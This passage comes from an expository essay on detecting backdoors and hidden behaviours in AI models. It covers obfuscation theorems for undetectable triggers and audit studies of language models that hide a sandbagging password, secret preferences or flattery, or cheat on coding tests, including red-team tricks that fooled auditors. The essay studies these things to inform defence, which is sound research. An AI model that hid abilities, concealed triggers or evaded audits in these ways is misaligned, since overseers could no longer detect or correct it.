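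The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December affect particular algorithms. Losing one candidate one-way function does not refute the assumption that some one-way function exists, and the newer post-quantum standards rely on other candidates. The weaknesses would matter more for a planted trigger or a filter theorem that used one of the broken algorithms.

If every candidate failed, the theorems about filters and triggers would still be valid as if–then statements, but their conditions would no longer hold. Output tests would be no better at detecting failures in random places, and excluding a failure rate of one in a million would still take about three million clean tests.

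## What access to weights and activations adds

Someone who has a model's weights can run the model as often as they like, so in principle they can learn at least as much as a tester who sees only outputs. Whether they can learn more depends on how readable the weights are, because obfuscation can hide what a program does.

### Code that always gives something away

An ideal obfuscator would scramble a program's code so that anyone holding it could learn only what they could have learned by running the program. For models scrambled this way, weight access would add nothing. Barak, Goldreich, Impagliazzo, Rudich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

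A simple version of the argument uses two programs. The first, C, outputs a secret 100-bit string β if its input is a secret password α, and 0 otherwise. The second, D, takes the code of another program as input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Suppose we want to know whether C has a password or always outputs 0. If we can only query the two programs, we have to guess α, or give D a program that outputs β, which we can't write without knowing β. If we have C's code, we can give it to D, which outputs 1 if C has a password. This works however thoroughly someone has scrambled C's code, because the scrambled code still computes the same function.

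Barak and colleagues use any one-way function to combine the two roles in a single program. Anyone who has the code of an efficient program that computes the same function can quickly recover the original source code. An efficient algorithm that can only query the program cannot guess one particular bit of information about that source code noticeably better than chance. If factoring is hard, such programs exist even among circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which resemble simple neural networks.

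The theorem doesn't show that every program is readable. C is exposed only because D is available and contains the secret. Without D, a programmer could write C to store f(α) instead of α, as in the login system described earlier, and a reader would see that C checks for a password but could not work out which one. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they don't rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation. One weaker kind, the indistinguishability obfuscation that Sahai and Waters used, hides only which of two equivalent programs was scrambled, but that is enough to hide a trigger from a reader.

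### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the full description of a model and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a model from some class, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
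3. The attacker alters the model so that its answer on the trigger changes, while at most a fraction ε of all its answers change.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary random input, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The order matters because if the attacker could choose both the original and the altered model after seeing the trigger, it could make each look like the other, and the defender could only guess which was altered.

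A defender with unlimited computing power can train new models on the suspect model's answers. Suppose the attacker may change one answer in a million. A random sample of 200,000 answers has about an 82% chance of containing none of the changed ones, so a model trained on it will probably give the original answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new models, and flags the input if the majority answer differs from the suspect model's.

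How well this works depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. The chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, and no defender can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Since the vote uses only the model's answers, reading the weights hardly helps a defender with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of them, the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

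Weights can matter more when the defender's time is limited. Christiano and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about input bits until they reach a leaf that holds the answer. On uniformly random inputs, a leaf that is 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its answer on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the altered tree, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. At most one input in a trillion can do so, which means at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more questions deep. In the original tree, fewer than 0.1% of inputs get that far. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag any input that reaches 20, which takes a single run of the tree and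 no training.

For programs in general, no such shortcut exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute random-looking answers. To plant the trigger, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works on every input except the trigger, stores the wrong answer for that input, and obfuscates the program again.

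We can show why a reader can't detect this by comparing both programs with a third, which has the punctured key but stores the right answer. The third program computes the same function as the original, so the obfuscator hides the difference between those two. It differs from the altered program only in the stored answer, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is right. An efficient defender who reads the whole program therefore does hardly better than guessing at random.

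It is unclear which model classes between decision trees and arbitrary programs can be defended efficiently. If an efficient algorithm can learn every model in a class from examples, the voting defence is efficient too. But relative to a random oracle, some classes can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. One such class consists of functions that are too random to learn, each with a description that lists the single input whose answer someone has overwritten. A defender only has to check whether the input it receives is the listed one. A central open problem listed by AISI is to find a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

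### Attackers who can only add training data

The attacker in the obfuscation theorem writes the program directly. Many real attackers can only insert examples into the training data, which limits what they can hide.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. The rule influences training only through the labels of the examples. If training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule, training is a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way.

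Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success rose with the defender's when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the rule came from a standard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which are often the hardest thing to get, and access to the weights does not provide them. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the randomness used in training, or tailor the training inputs to the secret.

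### Removing a trigger without finding it

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and her co-authors also constructed triggers that an efficient defender can't detect even after reading all the weights. The later method by Goldwasser and colleagues, which corrected the fraud detector's answers in the earlier example, needs only queries. If the true answers have the right structure, this method can neutralise such a trigger without detecting it or reading the weights.

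The method works partly because its goal is modest. Goldwasser and colleagues want only an accurate model whose answers would be nearly the same with or without a planted trigger, whereas Christiano and colleagues' defender in effect has to recover the original model's answer to a given input. For yes-or-no functions that depend on only a few input bits, and for shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can build a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

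A more common defence, randomised smoothing, averages a model's answers at points close to the input. Smoothing fails against a planted trigger because the attacker can corrupt every point near the chosen input without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues instead query points that could lie anywhere in the distribution, where most of the model's answers are still correct.

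### When queries reveal what a model knows

Outputs sometimes reveal what one might expect to find only in the weights. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can pursue many different goals, its model of its environment can be recovered from its choices alone, and they show how to do it. The recovered model gives the probability that each action leads to each result.

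Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and we want to find out this number. We let the robot choose between two goals for 100 pushes, which are to get at most k openings or to get more than k. Before pushing, it must turn left if it chooses the first goal and right if it chooses the second. A competent robot chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed. As we repeat the question with higher values of k, its choice switches from right to left at around k = 30. We learn the probability from the robot's first move each time, without watching it push the door.

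The error in the estimate is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where p is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For p = 30%, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 2.2 percentage points. The method doesn't work for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct one that makes optimal choices whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

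They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment and, if δ is below 1/2, to agents that act partly at random.

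The method depends mainly on the assumption that the agent is competent, which ensures that what the agent knows affects what it does. C's answers to ordinary inputs, by contrast, have nothing to do with its password. An agent that deliberately performed badly would not meet the assumption. The method recovers facts about the environment, not the agent's motives, since the tester supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues add that an agent may know more than its choices show, for example if it plans badly, and that methods that read activations might then do better.

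### What a probe can guarantee

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's internal state from its activations. After giving bounds for testers that see only outputs, Srivastava states a theorem about probes. The theorem assumes that the model has a single hidden state that is either on or off, that the tester knows the probe's accuracy, and that the tester has inputs from real use.

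Let γ be the probe's accuracy when the state is on, plus its accuracy when the state is off, minus 1. To estimate the risk in use to within e with probability at least 1 − η, the theorem requires 18/(γ²e²) × ln(12/η) inputs from real use and the same number from testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time in both states, estimating the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million inputs from each source.

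The proof mistakenly drops a factor when it corrects for the probe's errors. Suppose the state is on for 10% of inputs in use, and the model fails on exactly those inputs. With the same probe, the published formula gives a failure rate of 1.2% instead of 10%, however many samples the tester has.

Under these assumptions, a tester with inputs from real use and a way to grade the answers can get reliable estimates without a probe, by averaging the grades. About 18,500 answers are enough for the same precision, and the estimate is reliable because of the samples, not access to the weights. A probe would be more useful if nobody could grade the answers, or if it could catch dangerous inputs as they arrive. The tester would then need to find an accurate probe, which the theorem assumes they already have.

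### Audits of models with planted secrets

Experiments show that activations can contain information that never appears in a model's output. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that output hints about a secret word but not the word itself. When the researchers converted one model's intermediate activations directly into word probabilities, the secret word "smile" stood out around layers 30 to 37.

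Activations don't always contain the information an overseer is looking for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tools that read activations beat plain questioning, but in one setting they did worse than other prompt-based attacks. A model can refuse a direct request for the secret without retrieving it, so its activations may not contain the secret.

Finding the secret is harder when someone is trying to mislead the auditor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which hid some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to work out which ones. The red team made the other three look suspicious by giving them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

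The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The red team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model's answers, which defeated the output-only methods. Probes did better and flagged one sandbagging model, but the odd habits also triggered them.

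In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. As with planted triggers, the sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than those hidden by a model that nobody deliberately trained to sandbag.

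Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools directly in a larger experiment, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

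| Tools available to the agent | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written beginnings for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
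| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the models' outputs, although they needed more control over the input than a chat window gives. Five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

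Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. In one group of models that criticised AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with each of two output-only tools. No activation tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made that model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

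The experiment measures how well one agent uses its tools, not how much information the weights contain. With models that cheated on programming tests, one tool found activations related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. People may do better with such clues. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

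Output-only methods have also been competitive in the related task of describing how two models differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model comparing outputs did about as well as a method that read activations.

### What planted behaviours say about worst cases

A successful audit doesn't refute the obfuscation theorem, which is a worst-case result and requires only that *some* programs hide their triggers from every efficient reader. Finding 58% of the behaviours in 56 models shows that those behaviours were not hidden that well. Nobody used an obfuscator in these experiments, so they don't show whether an audit would succeed against one.

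The theorem also doesn't explain the 42% that the best tool missed. Some of those failures had ordinary causes, such as an agent that misread a clue. The theorem can't predict failure rates because it doesn't establish how often training produces a model like the one in the proof. Researchers chose the planted behaviours, so the success rates may not apply to problems that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces in the activations, which may make their models easier to audit.

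I think the worst case matters most to a buyer who receives weights from a seller they don't trust. The seller could have written any weights, including obfuscated ones, so a clean audit may mean only that the seller hid the trigger well. A developer who controlled the training run has less reason to worry about deliberate obfuscation. Kaneko's theorem offers some support for this by showing that poisoned labels alone can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. But the defender in that theorem copies the rule by repeating the training, not by reading the weights, so even an easily learned rule could be hard to find in the finished model.
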